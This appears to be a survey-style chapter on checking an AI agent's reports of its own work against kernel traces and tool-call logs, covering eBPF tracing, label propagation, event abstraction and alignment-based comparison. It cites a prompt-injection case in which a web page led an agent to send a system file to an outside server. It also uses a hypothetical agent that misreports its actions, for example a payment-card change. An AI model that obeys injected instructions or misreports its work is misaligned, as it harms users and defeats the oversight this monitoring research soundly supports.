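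Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight also tries to identify the agent step that caused an event, without any cooperation from the agent or the programs it starts. It uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to particular operations, such as starting a process or opening a file. The kernel loads a program only after verifying that it will finish and access memory safely.

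AgentSight collects two streams of data and uses three signals to link them. The first stream contains the agent's conversation with the model, which is normally encrypted in transit. To capture it as plain text, AgentSight attaches probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions that programs commonly use to send and receive encrypted data, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. The second stream contains kernel events, including process starts, file opens and network connections.

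**Process lineage** relies on every process having a parent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a system called Argus tracks these relationships. The kernel keeps a table of process numbers that starts with the agent and its existing descendants. When a process in the table starts a child, the kernel adds the child, and when a process exits, the kernel removes it. Every other probe looks up the current process in the table and ignores the event if the process isn't there. Exited processes have to be removed because Linux reuses process numbers, and an old entry could make an unrelated program look like the agent's.

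Process lineage is good evidence that an event belongs to the run, but it identifies the step only when each tool call starts its own process. File edits that the harness performs itself all come from the same process, and a server that the agent started ten steps ago is still the agent's descendant.

**Temporal proximity** links an event to a model response if the event follows within a short window, which AgentSight sets at 100 to 500 milliseconds. This works for the first events of a quick command. But compiling a repository, one of AgentSight's test tasks, took about 92 seconds, so nearly all of its events must have fallen outside any single window. If a user has to approve a command, that can also delay its start by far more than half a second.

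**Argument matching** looks for text from the model's response, such as a filename, web address or command, in the arguments of later system calls. A match on a distinctive filename is convincing, but a common one like `config.json` could match by chance. The method misses anything the response doesn't mention. In the earlier `check-deps.py` example, the model's command included the name of the script but not the credentials file that the script read.

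Zheng and colleagues write that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they give no rule for what the software does when the signals disagree. They measured the slowdown on three tasks with Claude Code, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
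| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, which seems low enough for everyday use. The differences between tasks may be noise, because there were so few runs and the remote model's response time varies.

In one case study, an agent had to download and build a program, but hidden instructions on a web page led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page fetch to the outgoing connection, and merged them into 37. A second language model then read the merged trace.

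The reduction from 521 to 37 makes the record much easier to read, but it doesn't show that the events were merged correctly, because software that merged unrelated events would also produce a short list. A team of six coding agents was a harder case, and its record still contained 3,153 events after merging. These agents were subagents of Claude Code and probably shared an ancestor process, so lineage would have been little help in telling them apart, and their time windows would often have overlapped.

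### Labels that travel with files and connections

None of these signals can link the scheduled job described earlier to the agent step that caused it, because the job runs after the agent has exited. The system's scheduler starts the job, so it is not a descendant of the agent, and no model response occurs within half a second of it. AgentSight's process filter would exclude the event.

AgentLoupe, from Bao and colleagues, handles this by attaching a label to the things the agent touches. Its eBPF probes recognise a new prompt in the traffic to the model and give it a number, the chain ID. The kernel then passes that number on at these points:

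| Operation | Label passes from | Label passes to |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts a child | The parent | The child |
| A process writes a file | The process | The file |
| A process opens a file | The file | The process |
| A process executes a file | The file | The process |
| A process connects or sends data | The process | The network socket |
| A process receives data | The network socket | The process |

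In the test with this job, the agent wrote a script and an entry in the scheduler's table, and both files received the label. When the scheduler later opened and ran them, the label passed to the new process and then to the network connection it made. Bao and colleagues could therefore trace the connection back to the original request. The same method would help check harmless claims. If an agent reports that it scheduled a nightly backup, the label would connect each night's run to the session that set it up.

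This case's record contained 165 entries from five exchanges with the model, all in one chain, so the label seems to identify the request rather than the individual tool call. If one prompt covers the whole flight booking, e1 and e5 would have the same number.

### Stopping labels from spreading

Labels that pass through every file and process can soon reach most of a computer. Suppose the agent saves `itinerary.pdf` and a desktop search program opens it to index the text. The search program picks up the label, and so does every file it writes afterwards. Security researchers call this dependency explosion.

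Bao and colleagues limit it in several ways. Each independent prompt starts a new chain so that separate requests don't merge, and the new chain is linked to the old one if there was an influence. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from one session can't replace a label from another. AgentLoupe still records the refused transfers as links between chains. Users can also make labels expire or exclude known sources of noise. Only expiry and exclusion would stop the search program, and an expiry time short enough to do so might also cut off a job that runs once a month.

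Passing labels causes much of AgentLoupe's slowdown. In tests with five runs per task, the full system added 4.5% to the time for understanding a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling. With label passing switched off, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%. AgentSight added between 1.7% and 4.5% on the same machine.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, write similar rules as a formula, which makes the spread easy to follow. A list τ has one entry for each process and file, with 1 for anything connected to the agent and 0 for everything else. Each event gives a table C with a single 1, in the row of the item that passes something on and the column of the item that receives it. The new list is

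τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with yes-or-no values and ∨ means "or". Take the agent, the itinerary and the search program, in that order. The list starts as (1, 0, 0). When the agent writes the file, it becomes (1, 1, 0), and when the search program reads the file, it becomes (1, 1, 1). Nothing in the formula turns a 1 back into a 0.

Agent-Warden is stricter than AgentLoupe about file access, because it marks a process only after a successful read, while AgentLoupe passes the label when a process opens the file. But Agent-Warden also marks the parent when a marked child exits, even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Linux sometimes reassigns an orphaned process to a system manager such as `systemd`, which would then receive the mark. Under their rule for child processes, every service the manager started afterwards would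 inherit the mark.

Agent-Warden can also lose a file's mark, because it keeps the mark only while the kernel holds that file's details in memory. A restart or a shortage of memory can erase it, so a scheduled job that runs after a reboot would lose its link to the agent. The system also doesn't follow data through pipes, shared memory or network connections.

### Dividing one process into separate jobs

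Lineage and labels work poorly when one process does many jobs. A web server may answer thousands of requests in a single process, and system events alone don't show which request led to which file read. Investigators of computer break-ins had this problem before AI agents existed. They use provenance graphs, which show processes, files and connections as points and the events between them as arrows. The software that builds such a graph treats each output of a process as dependent on all its earlier inputs, to avoid missing a cause.

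In 2020, Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, in *OmegaLog*, proposed using the application's own log messages to divide up its work. The method has three stages:

1. **Before use**, OmegaLog analyses the compiled program to find the log messages it can print and the orders in which they can appear. If "Accepted connection" and "Closed connection" repeat in a loop, each pass through the loop is probably one job.
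2. **While the program runs**, a kernel module catches each log message as the program writes it. The module adds the process number, thread number and time, and stores the message alongside the system events.
3. **During an investigation**, OmegaLog matches the messages to the expected order, divides the system events into jobs and attaches the messages to the job they describe.

A request for `form.html` then appears separately in the graph, with the log line that describes it and the file read that served it. OmegaLog slowed the tested applications by 4% on average. It recovered the text of at least 95% of the logging statements in 12 of 18 programs, but only 64% in the database PostgreSQL and 31% in the download tool `wget`, mostly because those two programs pass their messages through a translation library. The approach also needs programs that log their work. Of 79 long-running programs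 that Hassan and colleagues surveyed, 15, including all four PDF readers, printed no useful message for a new event.

Like the web server, an agent harness is one long-running process that performs many tool calls and logs each one. Joining its log lines to system events by process, thread and time could separate two file edits that the harness made itself, which lineage cannot do. OmegaLog would need changes first, because it analyzes only programs compiled from C or C++ and doesn't handle asynchronous programs, in which one thread switches between unfinished jobs. A harness that runs several tool calls at once may well be asynchronous.

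### How many of the links are right

Neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe has a measured accuracy for its links. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight's overhead and described three cases. Bao and colleagues also relied on case studies for AgentLoupe, and write that the false-positive and false-negative rates of their labels "remain unquantified". A case study can show that a system found the link its designers were looking for, but not how many wrong links it made. Agent-Warden reproduced its expected chain in all 30 runs for each combination of two versions and two processor types, but every run used the same prepared sequence of events, so the result shows repeatability on only one case.

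The accuracy of these links can be measured. *Nahida* (2023), which carries trace identifiers through the kernel for ordinary web services, reports a tracing accuracy of more than 92%. For agents, researchers could extend King and colleagues' test by giving every tool call its own tag, including calls that leave programs running in the background. They could then count the events that a system links to the wrong call and those it fails to link.

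Time windows are likely to be a large source of error. Suppose a program that the agent started earlier writes a file about once every five seconds. A 500-millisecond window would contain 0.1 of these writes on average, or about six chance matches over 59 tool calls, the median session length that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. A 100-millisecond window would reduce them to about one, but would miss more commands that are slow to start.

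The flight example shows how such a match could mislead a checker. Suppose that early in the session the agent started a sync program, which keeps running and copies travel documents from the airline account to the laptop. Later, the model returns a response with a request to open order 881 and a mention of `itinerary.pdf` as the file to email. The agent opens the order (event e6). Then, 310 milliseconds after the response, the sync program writes `itinerary.pdf` on its own timer (event e7).

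All three of AgentSight's signals link the write to opening order 881, which did not cause it. The sync program is a descendant of the agent, the write falls within the window, and the filename appears in the response. The file could be the itinerary for an older trip, but the wrong link would make it look like the document for the new booking. If the agent then emailed that file, a checker could mark "emailed you the itinerary" as supported when the traveller had received the wrong one.

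AgentLoupe would avoid this mistake if the user had asked for the sync program in an earlier prompt, because the program would normally still have that prompt's label. If one prompt covered both tasks, the labels would be the same. The `TRACEPARENT` value in the sync program's environment would still identify the tool call that started it, if tracing was on and someone recorded the value.

A wrong link for e5, the write to the saved payment method, would do more harm. We have assumed so far that the agent sent this request. But the traveller could have updated the card from a phone in the same minute, and the airline's log would show the same account, path and status code. If the checker linked e5 to the agent, it would flag the agent's report as false because of a change that the traveller made. On the agent's own machine, probes on the encryption functions, like those AgentSight uses for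 model traffic, could show whether the agent sent the PUT request, as long as its web client uses a library that the probes cover. Without evidence from such probes or some other link between e5 and the agent, the checker should mark the claim about the card as unresolved.

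## Grouping low-level events into named activities

Once a checker knows which events the agent caused, it can group them into activities and compare these with the report. Van Zelst and colleagues define this step, event abstraction, as a function α that takes a trace σ and returns a sequence of activities σ′:

α(σ) = σ′, normally with |σ′| ≤ |σ|

Here |σ| is the number of events in the trace. The flight log has seven events, and a useful function might group them into four or five activities with names a traveller would recognise.

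The definition doesn't require the activities to be right, so a function that turned every trace into the single activity "worked on the task" would satisfy it. The hard part is deciding which events belong together and what to call them.

### How the methods differ

Van Zelst and colleagues compared 21 methods along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Choices | Example from an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
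| Supervision | The log alone, or extra input such as a process model or labelled events | A list of the actions an airline's website offers |
| Interleaving | Events of one activity must be adjacent, or may mix with others | Editing a file while the tests run |
| Output | One sequence, or probabilities over several activities | A request that is probably part of a booking |
| Type of data | Separate events, or continuous signals | HTTP requests are separate events |
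| Extra information | Order only, or also times, the people responsible and other recorded data | The arguments of a tool call |
| Event types and activity types | Each event type has one activity, or may belong to several | Opening an order, either to book or to check it |
| Single events and single activities | Each event counts once, or may count towards several activities | One commit that contains two fixes |

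Interleaving, shared event types and extra information matter most for agents. An agent may start a long test run and edit a file while it runs, and a method that groups only adjacent events would split the test run in two. Shared event types are even more common, because agents do much of their work with a few general tools. In a tool-call log, running the tests and deleting a folder may both appear as `bash`. They differ only in their arguments, so a method that uses only the order of event types can't tell them apart. Thirteen of the 21 methods allow one event type to belong to several activities, but only three use recorded data other than times and the people or machines responsible for the events.

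### Finding groups without names

Some methods need only a log and look for recurring sequences in it. In the flight log, `GET /offers` occurs twice in a row if the offer numbers are left out, so a method that collapses immediate repeats would treat the two requests as one unit. With logs from many bookings, it would probably also find that a search usually comes first.

In *Mining Activity Clusters From Low-level Event Logs*, Günther and van der Aalst use more than repetition to group events. They assume that the events of one activity belong to the same case, come from the same person, occur close together in time and change the same set of data fields, which they call the activity's footprint. Their method scans the log for clusters of such events, combines these into larger clusters and keeps the ones most likely to be activities.

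In the example log, an employee called Brian enters a customer's name and address in just over four minutes. Meanwhile, a colleague called Stewie fills in the details of a complaint, so their events are mixed, but they can be told apart by person and case number. More than an hour later, Brian enters another customer's details in a different order, but the footprint is the same.

These clues are weaker for agents. One agent usually produces every event, so knowing who acted doesn't help group them, and events within the same second may be unrelated. The footprint is still useful, but finding it takes many traces of similar work, and a single session may contain an important action like e5 only once. The groups also have no names, and as van Zelst and colleagues point out, a recurring pattern isn't guaranteed to be a meaningful activity.

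**Hidden Markov models** treat activities as hidden states that produce the visible events. The model has two sets of probabilities: aᵢⱼ, the chance that activity j comes next after activity i, and bⱼ(e), the chance that activity j produces event e. One method in van Zelst and colleagues' review learns such a model from unlabelled traces, using the fit to the data to choose the number of states. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of activities for a trace. For each event eₜ and each activity j, it calculates

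vₜ(j) = bⱼ(eₜ) × the largest value of vₜ₋₁(i) × aᵢⱼ over all activities i

This is the probability of the most probable path that ends in activity j. The algorithm stores the i that gave the largest value, and after the last event it follows the stored values back to the start.

In the flight log, events e4 to e6 are creating the order, writing to the payment method and opening the order. For illustration, we assume that customers sometimes save a card while booking but rarely change a card as a separate task just after starting a booking.

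| Probability | Book | Change payment method | View order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes next after "Book" | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Comes next after "Change payment method" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Produces a write to the payment method | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Produces a request to open an order | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose e4 certainly belongs to "Book", so its path starts with a probability of 1. For e5, staying in "Book" scores 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, and switching to "Change payment method" scores 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. For e6, the best path ends in "View order". A path ending there scores 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.0076 if e5 was part of the booking and 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 if e5 was a separate change. The algorithm therefore returns Book, Book, View order, and treats the write to the saved card as part of the booking.

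The calculation is correct, since this is the most probable reading under the model. But this reading obscures the event the user most needs to know about, and a single output sequence doesn't show that the two readings were close in probability.

**Time gaps** offer a simpler way to divide a trace. The session-based approach in *From Low-Level Events to Activities* (2019) starts a new group after a chosen period without events. This suits website browsing, because people tend to pause between tasks. An agent's pauses often have other causes, such as a slow model response or a wait for the user's approval. If the user takes 40 seconds to approve the flight purchase, a ten-second threshold would probably produce two activities, one containing the search and offers and the other containing the booking, the card and the saved file.

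### Taking names from documentation

Written instructions can supply the names that these methods lack. Baier, Mendling and Weske (2014), in *Bridging abstraction layers in process mining*, start with a process model, its work instructions and an event log, and then proceed in four phases:

1. A program extracts the nouns from each activity's name and instructions, because these usually name the things that staff work on.
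2. It extracts the nouns from the event names too, and proposes a link wherever two nouns match. It splits compound words and removes endings, so the German "Fachgruppe" matches "Skillgruppen". An expert then deletes wrong links and adds missing ones.
3. The expert writes conditions for events that could belong to several activities. In an IT support process, for example, selecting the affected component belongs to the first diagnosis if a first-level agent does it, but to the closing check if someone has already documented a solution.
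4. The program divides the events of each activity into separate performances of it.

Baier and colleagues tested this on two processes at a German IT outsourcing company, incident handling and change management. The automatic matching found 70% of the correct links for incidents and 86% for changes, but only 29% and 43% of the links it proposed were correct. Most of the correct matches came from the detailed instructions rather than the activity names.

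The experts then wrote 73 conditions for the 22 shared event types in the incident process and 144 for the 40 in the change process. They found no errors in how these conditions assigned events to activity types. That is a good result for hand-written conditions, but the experts were checking a mapping they had helped write.

The fourth phase shows how much depends on separating repeated performances correctly. Baier and colleagues compared simpler rules with the experts' own division and measured the share of events that ended up in the right performance:

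| Rule | Incidents | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all events of an activity in one case as a single performance | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| Allow at most one event of another activity in between | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| Allow no other event in between | 73.4% | 51.2% |

Grouping only adjacent events failed for almost half of the change events because staff worked on several things at once. Never dividing an activity's events into separate runs worked best, but only because these processes rarely repeated an activity. Coding agents run the same tests repeatedly, so this rule would combine a failed run with a later successful one.

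Such errors also affect any later comparison. For the change process, the measured agreement with the official process model ranged from 77.8% to 85.4% depending on the rule, compared with 83.8% when the experts' division was used. An agent could similarly appear to have misreported its work because the checker grouped the events badly.

For agents, a website's API documentation could replace the work instructions. `PUT /profile/payment-method` would probably be easy to link to "Change payment method". But Baier and colleagues leave verbs out of the matching because including them produced many more false matches. Matching a web log requires verbs, since `POST /orders` and `GET /orders/881` share a noun and only the HTTP method shows that the first creates an order and the second opens one.

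A hierarchy of terms can help when the report is vaguer than the documentation. *Domain-Specific Event Abstraction* (Klessascheck, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2021) uses medical ontologies (structured collections of concepts and their relationships) to bring hospital events to a common level of detail. A similar hierarchy for the airline could place "change payment method" under "update profile", so e5 would match either phrase in a report.

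Baier (2015), in *Matching events and activities*, adds methods that use the order of activities in a process model to narrow down the possible links between events and activities. A checker shouldn't take that order from the agent's report, because the order is one of the things it has to test. If the agent reports that it ran the tests after its last edit, the matching would favour readings of the events that make this true.

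### Writing patterns for each activity

Experts can also directly describe what an activity looks like in the log. In *Guided Process Discovery*, Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues (2018) call such a description an activity pattern. Their running example comes from a Norwegian hospital, where a digital whiteboard records changes of nurse and signals from the patients' rooms.

| Activity | Pattern |
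|---|---|
| Shift | The responsible nurse changes. Within 30 minutes the new nurse visits the patient, which produces signal 1 and then signal 0. |
| Alarm | The patient calls for help (signal 4). Signal 1 follows within ten minutes, and then signal 0. |
| Handover | The responsible nurse changes, with no visit. |

The analyst combines the patterns into one model by stating which activities can follow each other, overlap or repeat. Here, a shift and an alarm may come in either order but can't overlap, while a handover can happen at any time. A program then aligns this model with the trace by finding the explanation with the fewest or least heavily penalized mismatches.

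Between minutes 310 and 315, the whiteboard recorded signal 4, signal 1, a change of nurse and signal 0. The program classifies these events as an alarm with a handover in the middle. They could also be an alarm followed by a shift, but then two steps would be missing from the log. The method can therefore handle interleaved work and an event type that belongs to several activities.

The program can also recognise an activity when a step is missing from the log. Earlier in the log, signal 4 at minute 185 and signal 1 at minute 194 have no matching signal 0. The program recognises an alarm, inserts the missing step and gives it the time of the preceding event. Mannhardt and colleagues measure such mismatches with a *matching error*, the share of an activity's steps that are missing or have the wrong data. The two alarms in the example have six steps in total and one is missing, so the error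 is 1/6, or about 0.17.

This tolerance is useful in a hospital with incomplete records, but it could create false evidence about an agent. Suppose the pattern for "Book" is `POST /orders` followed by `GET /orders/{id}`, and no pattern covers viewing an order. If the log contains only the GET request, the program might insert the POST, and the new log would show a booking that no system had recorded. The user can set the penalty for each mismatch, so a checker should use that setting to keep the program from inserting any event that would decide whether a claim is true.

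Events that fit no pattern are also a problem, because the program leaves them out of the new log. A checker should list them separately, since an action that nobody wrote a pattern for may be one that the agent left out of its report.

Patterns can come from the log as well as from experts. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) explains that the same alignment works with local process models, which are small models of frequent behaviour that a program finds in the log. *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models* (2017) combines the two techniques. Finding patterns automatically saves the work of writing them, but someone still has to name them.

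### The flight log as activities

Five simple patterns are enough for the flight log. The model allows them to occur in any order and any number of times.

| Activity | Pattern | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | `GET /search`, then at least two requests for `GET /offers/{id}` | e1, e2, e3 |
| Book | `POST /orders` with status 201 | e4 |
| Change payment method | `PUT /profile/payment-method` with status 200 | e5 |
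| View order | `GET /orders/{id}` with status 200 | e6 |
| Save file | A write to a local file | e7 |

The seven events become five activities:

α(⟨e1, …, e7⟩) = ⟨Compare fares, Book, Change payment method, View order, Save file⟩

Every event fits a pattern and no step is missing, so the matching error is zero. But some of the names imply more than the evidence shows, because it doesn't establish whether the card changed or which flight the agent booked. The checker needs the events grouped under these names to reach a verdict.

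Different patterns could fit just as well. Someone who had studied the airline's checkout might define "Book" as creating an order, possibly saving a card, and then opening the order. The result would be the sequence Compare fares, Book, Save file, again with no matching error. The write to the payment method would no longer appear, so nothing in the sequence would contradict the claim that the agent left the card unchanged.

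The matching error measures only how well a set of patterns fits, so it can't show which set is better. It is safer to give every action that a user might object to, such as a payment, a deletion or a change to an account, its own pattern and to leave it out of all others. This takes work for each service, and van Zelst and colleagues doubt that a general method will replace that work. They expect most new methods to suit particular domains or kinds of data.

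### Learning from labelled events

A program can learn the grouping from traces that people have already labelled. *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques* (Tax, 2016) trains a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores possible sequences of labels for a trace. Like a hidden Markov model, it takes neighbouring labels into account. It can also use many features of each event, such as its time or the person responsible, without modelling how each activity produces them. The trained model then labels the events in new traces.

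A follow-up, *Mining Process Model Descriptions of Daily Life through Event Abstraction* (2017), applied this approach to three smart-home sensor datasets. Process models built from the grouped events were more precise than those built from the raw sensor data, and they had labels that people could understand.

The follow-up proposes a score based on the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of adjacent items needed to turn one sequence into another. The score suits process mining because it compares whole sequences, but it gives every activity the same weight. If a program returned the flight sequence without "Change payment method", the distance would be one. Dividing by the five activities in the correct sequence gives a similarity of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Leaving out "View order" would give the same score, though that omission would matter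 much less to the user. A test for agent use should also report how often the program finds each kind of risky action.

Labelling traces also takes a lot of effort, and a program trained on one airline's website may not work on another's. Language models can reduce this effort. *IoT Miner* (2025) uses one to help turn raw industrial data, such as motor currents and speeds, into named activities without labelled examples. An earlier version needed people to supply the list of names.

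Web requests should be easier to name than motor currents, because their URL paths often contain ordinary words. But a language model can give a sensible name to a badly formed group. If it called e4, e5 and e6 "Complete checkout", few readers would suspect that the group contained an unwanted change to the saved card.

### Behaviour in operating-system logs

Operating-system logs are harder to group because they contain far more events, and many of these are routine. In one example in Zeng, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *WATSON*, installing a software package produces over 50,000 events. WATSON is a program that groups such events without hand-written descriptions of each activity. It has five main steps:

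1. **Represent the events.** WATSON turns each event into a triple of a process, a system call and the object it acts on. When the C compiler `cc1` reads a source file, for example, the triple is (`cc1`, read, `Pro1.c`).
2. **Learn from context.** It gives each part of a triple a list of 64 numbers, called a vector, and adjusts these so that the process plus the system call is close to the object. Since `a.c` and `b.c` both appear after `cc1` and "read", their vectors become similar even though the filenames differ.
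3. **Follow the data.** Starting from a file or network connection, it follows the flow of information forward in time, and treats the connected events as one instance of a behaviour. It stops at objects that would link almost everything, such as the shell's history file.
4. **Combine the events.** It removes routine events, gives the others weights and adds up their vectors. The weight of an event e is log(S/Sₑ), where S is the number of user sessions and Sₑ is the number that contain e.
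5. **Cluster the results.** It groups behaviours with similar combined vectors and shows an analyst one typical example from each group.

Zeng and colleagues tested WATSON on 17 everyday routines and eight simulated attacks, and it grouped behaviours with an average F1 score of 92.8%. It also reduced the material an analyst had to examine about a hundredfold. WATSON does not name the groups, so the analyst has to decide what each one represents.

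The paper's main example is an employee who tries to disguise a theft as programming. The employee copies `secret.txt` to a file called `Pro2.c`, runs the compiler on it and uploads it to GitHub. A real programming task would use the same tools. But the stolen text is not a valid program, so the compiler fails and no data flows from the source file to an executable file. WATSON therefore does not group the theft with ordinary compilation.

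The disguise in this example is poor. If the employee had hidden the text in a comment inside a working program, the program would have compiled and the most obvious difference would have disappeared. WATSON might still have detected the unusual access to the secret file, but the example doesn't test this.

Following the data could fill in much of what the tool-call log leaves out about an agent's shell commands. It could group the thousands of events behind one build command and separate them from the events of a file edit the agent made at the same time. The analyst would need to name each group only once, and a checker could reuse the name for similar behaviour in later sessions.

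### Activities in an agent's tool calls

Tool calls are easier to name because each one already includes the tool's name. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to turn every message in an agent's trace into an activity. They use the tool's name if there is one, otherwise an action label, and otherwise the command in a block of code. If none of these exists, they use the sender's role and the type of content. Across twelve public datasets, this gave between 6 and 42 different activities.

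The researchers then build a diagram with one state for each activity, plus a starting state. An arrow from one state to another means the second activity directly followed the first in at least one trace. An agent that searches, edits, searches again and runs a command produces a loop between "search" and "edit". The diagrams have only 7 to 43 states and can reproduce nearly all the steps in traces they had set aside for testing.

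This score shows that agents follow regular sequences, but not that the activities have the right names or level of detail. It stayed close to 1 at every level of detail that Cho and colleagues tried. If the rules called every message "step", the diagram would fit perfectly without describing what the agents did. The activities also correspond closely to the tools, so a checker would still have to combine several searches and page views into "compare fares".

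In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) use the calls' arguments to find out which calls depend on each other. They link two calls only if the later one uses a value that must have come from the earlier one, and not from the user, another call or a default setting. If the source remains unclear, they mark the link as only suspected.

An automated version, tested on 15,775 known links in template-generated travel conversations, had a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.943, for an F1 score of about 0.94. Linking each call to its neighbour scored 0.711 on the same data. This is good evidence that order alone is a poor guide to which calls belong together, at least in conversations as regular as these.

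In the flight log, e6 opens order 881. The log omits the server's response to e4, which might show that e4 created this order and that both events belong to the same booking. Without the response, we can only suspect the link, because order 881 could be an older trip. The body of the e4 request would be just as useful, since it would probably identify the offer the agent booked.

Arguments also help distinguish kinds of repetition. If an agent keeps changing a call until it succeeds, El Yadouni and Li treat the earlier calls as failed attempts. If the arguments refer to different items, such as one search for each song in a list, they keep all the calls as separate pieces of work. If only a page number increases, the calls form a loop through a long list. By this rule, e2 and e3 are separate because they open different offers. Treating e2 as a failed attempt at e3 would remove the evidence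 that the agent compared two fares.

TraceCompiler turns past sessions into efficient programs, so it keeps only the last of several attempts. A checker should keep every attempt, because a log with only the final test run would omit any earlier failures.

El Yadouni and Li also found that when their system combined reading and writing the same resource under one name, it sometimes lost the argument that proved a link. If e4 and e6 both became "use order", a checker would lose the order number and could no longer distinguish creating an order from opening one.

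### What grouping can destroy

Grouping can change the order of events. Suppose an agent edits a file at 10:00, runs the tests at 10:05 and edits the file again at 10:10. If both edits become one activity, "fix bug", with the first edit's timestamp, the sequence becomes "fix bug, run tests". A claim that the agent tested the finished fix would look true, although no test followed the last edit. Mannhardt and colleagues avoid this by recording when each activity starts and ends. In this example, "fix bug" would last from 10:00 to 10:10, with the tests in the middle.

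Many methods can drop rare events because they are designed to find common patterns. Cho and colleagues remove an arrow from their diagram if the step it represents occurred only once in all the traces, unless it was the only way to continue. This makes sense for predicting what an agent will do next, but a single unexpected deletion by the agent could be the most important event in a session. Baier and colleagues found that infrequent events can matter a great deal, and prefer to let an expert decide what to leave out.

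WATSON does the opposite, giving rarer events more weight, which helps them stand out. With natural logarithms, an event that occurs in one of 100 sessions has a weight of log 100, or about 4.6, while one that occurs in every session has a weight of zero. But WATSON adds together the events in a behaviour, so one harmful event could still have little effect on the total if the behaviour contains many events.

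Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of loss. Benzin, Park and Rinderle-Ma (2025), in *Synchronizing Process Model and Event Abstraction for Grounded Process Intelligence (Extended Version)*, start from a common problem in process mining. Analysts build a model from a log and then simplify the model, after which it no longer matches the log. Benzin and colleagues look for a way to group the log so that the two match again:

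pd(ea(L)) ≅ ma(pd(L))

Here L is the log, pd builds a model from a log, ma simplifies a model and ea groups the events. The symbol ≅ means that the two models are the same apart from the order in which some equivalent branches are written. Under this equation, grouping the events and then building a model must give the same result as building a model and then simplifying it.

Benzin and colleagues prove that this is possible for the Inductive Miner, a widely used way of building models, and for one way of simplifying those models. The proof covers the difficult case in which the simplified activity combines steps that are not next to each other. It builds on an earlier result that requires the log to contain every pair of consecutive steps the model allows. A single agent session would rarely contain all of these pairs, so the method would need logs from many similar sessions.

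Even then, the proof guarantees only that the log and the model agree on the order of activities. It doesn't cover other recorded data, such as arguments. If an analyst grouped creating an order and writing to the payment method under "Book", the grouped log and the simplified model could match exactly, but neither would show the change to the payment method.

A checker can limit these losses by keeping the original events with each activity. Baier and colleagues do part of this by storing the original event type in a separate field. In the flight example, "Book" would stay linked to e4 and "Change payment method" to e5, so the checker could look up the details when a claim depended on them. For a claim that the agent did not do something, it is safer to search all the original events.

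## Comparing the reported sequence with the recorded one

After grouping, a checker has two short sequences to compare. For the flight booking, the reported sequence is Compare fares, Book, Email itinerary. The recorded sequence is Compare fares, Book, Change payment method, View order, Save file. The agent's claim that it left the saved card unchanged isn't a step, so it doesn't belong in either sequence and needs a different kind of check.

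Conformance checking was developed for comparisons like this. Many early methods replayed the recorded events one by one on a process model. Most of them stopped at the first event that didn't fit, or guessed how to continue, according to van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*. The same three researchers instead treated the comparison as an optimisation problem in *Towards Robust Conformance Checking* and then in *Cost-based conformance checking using the A\* algorithm* (2011). Adriansyah wrote his doctoral thesis, *Aligning observed and modeled behavior* (2014), on this method.

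### Matched and unmatched steps

An alignment pairs the steps of the two sequences. A matched step pairs a claim with a recorded activity of the same name. Steps without a partner are claim-only if they appear in the report and log-only if they appear in the log. Papers on process mining call these three types synchronous moves, model moves and log moves, because they compare the log with a process model instead of a report. An alignment must keep every item of both sequences in its original order, so dropping or moving a step can't hide a mismatch.

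Each step has a cost, and the best alignment has the lowest total. Under the standard costs, a matched step is free and any other step costs 1. This is the cheapest alignment for the flight, with a second set of costs that we will come to shortly:

| Report | Log | Kind of step | Standard cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | Compare fares | Matched | 0 | 0 |
| Book | Book | Matched | 0 | 0 |
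| Email itinerary | – | Claim-only | 1 | 4 |
| – | Change payment method | Log-only | 1 | 2 |
| – | View order | Log-only | 1 | 0 |
| – | Save file | Log-only | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **4** | **8** |

A match means only that the names agree. For example, "book" matches even though the log doesn't show which flight the agent booked. So the checker still has to compare the details of each matched claim with its events.

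### Finding the cheapest alignment

Finding the cheapest alignment is a shortest-path problem. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i claims with the first j activities. It is the smallest of these values:

- D(i − 1, j) plus the cost of leaving claim i unmatched
- D(i, j − 1) plus the cost of leaving activity j unmatched
- D(i − 1, j − 1), if claim i and activity j have the same name

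A program can fill in a grid of these values from the top left. Each move down adds a claim-only step, each move right adds a log-only step, and each diagonal move adds a match.

| | Start | Compare fares | Book | Change payment method | View order | Save file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Compare fares** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Book** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
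| **Email itinerary** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right cell gives the total cost of 4, and tracing the choices back to the start gives the alignment. Four alignments have this cost, because the email can go before, between or after the three log-only steps. Its position is therefore arbitrary and is not evidence of when the agent might have sent it.

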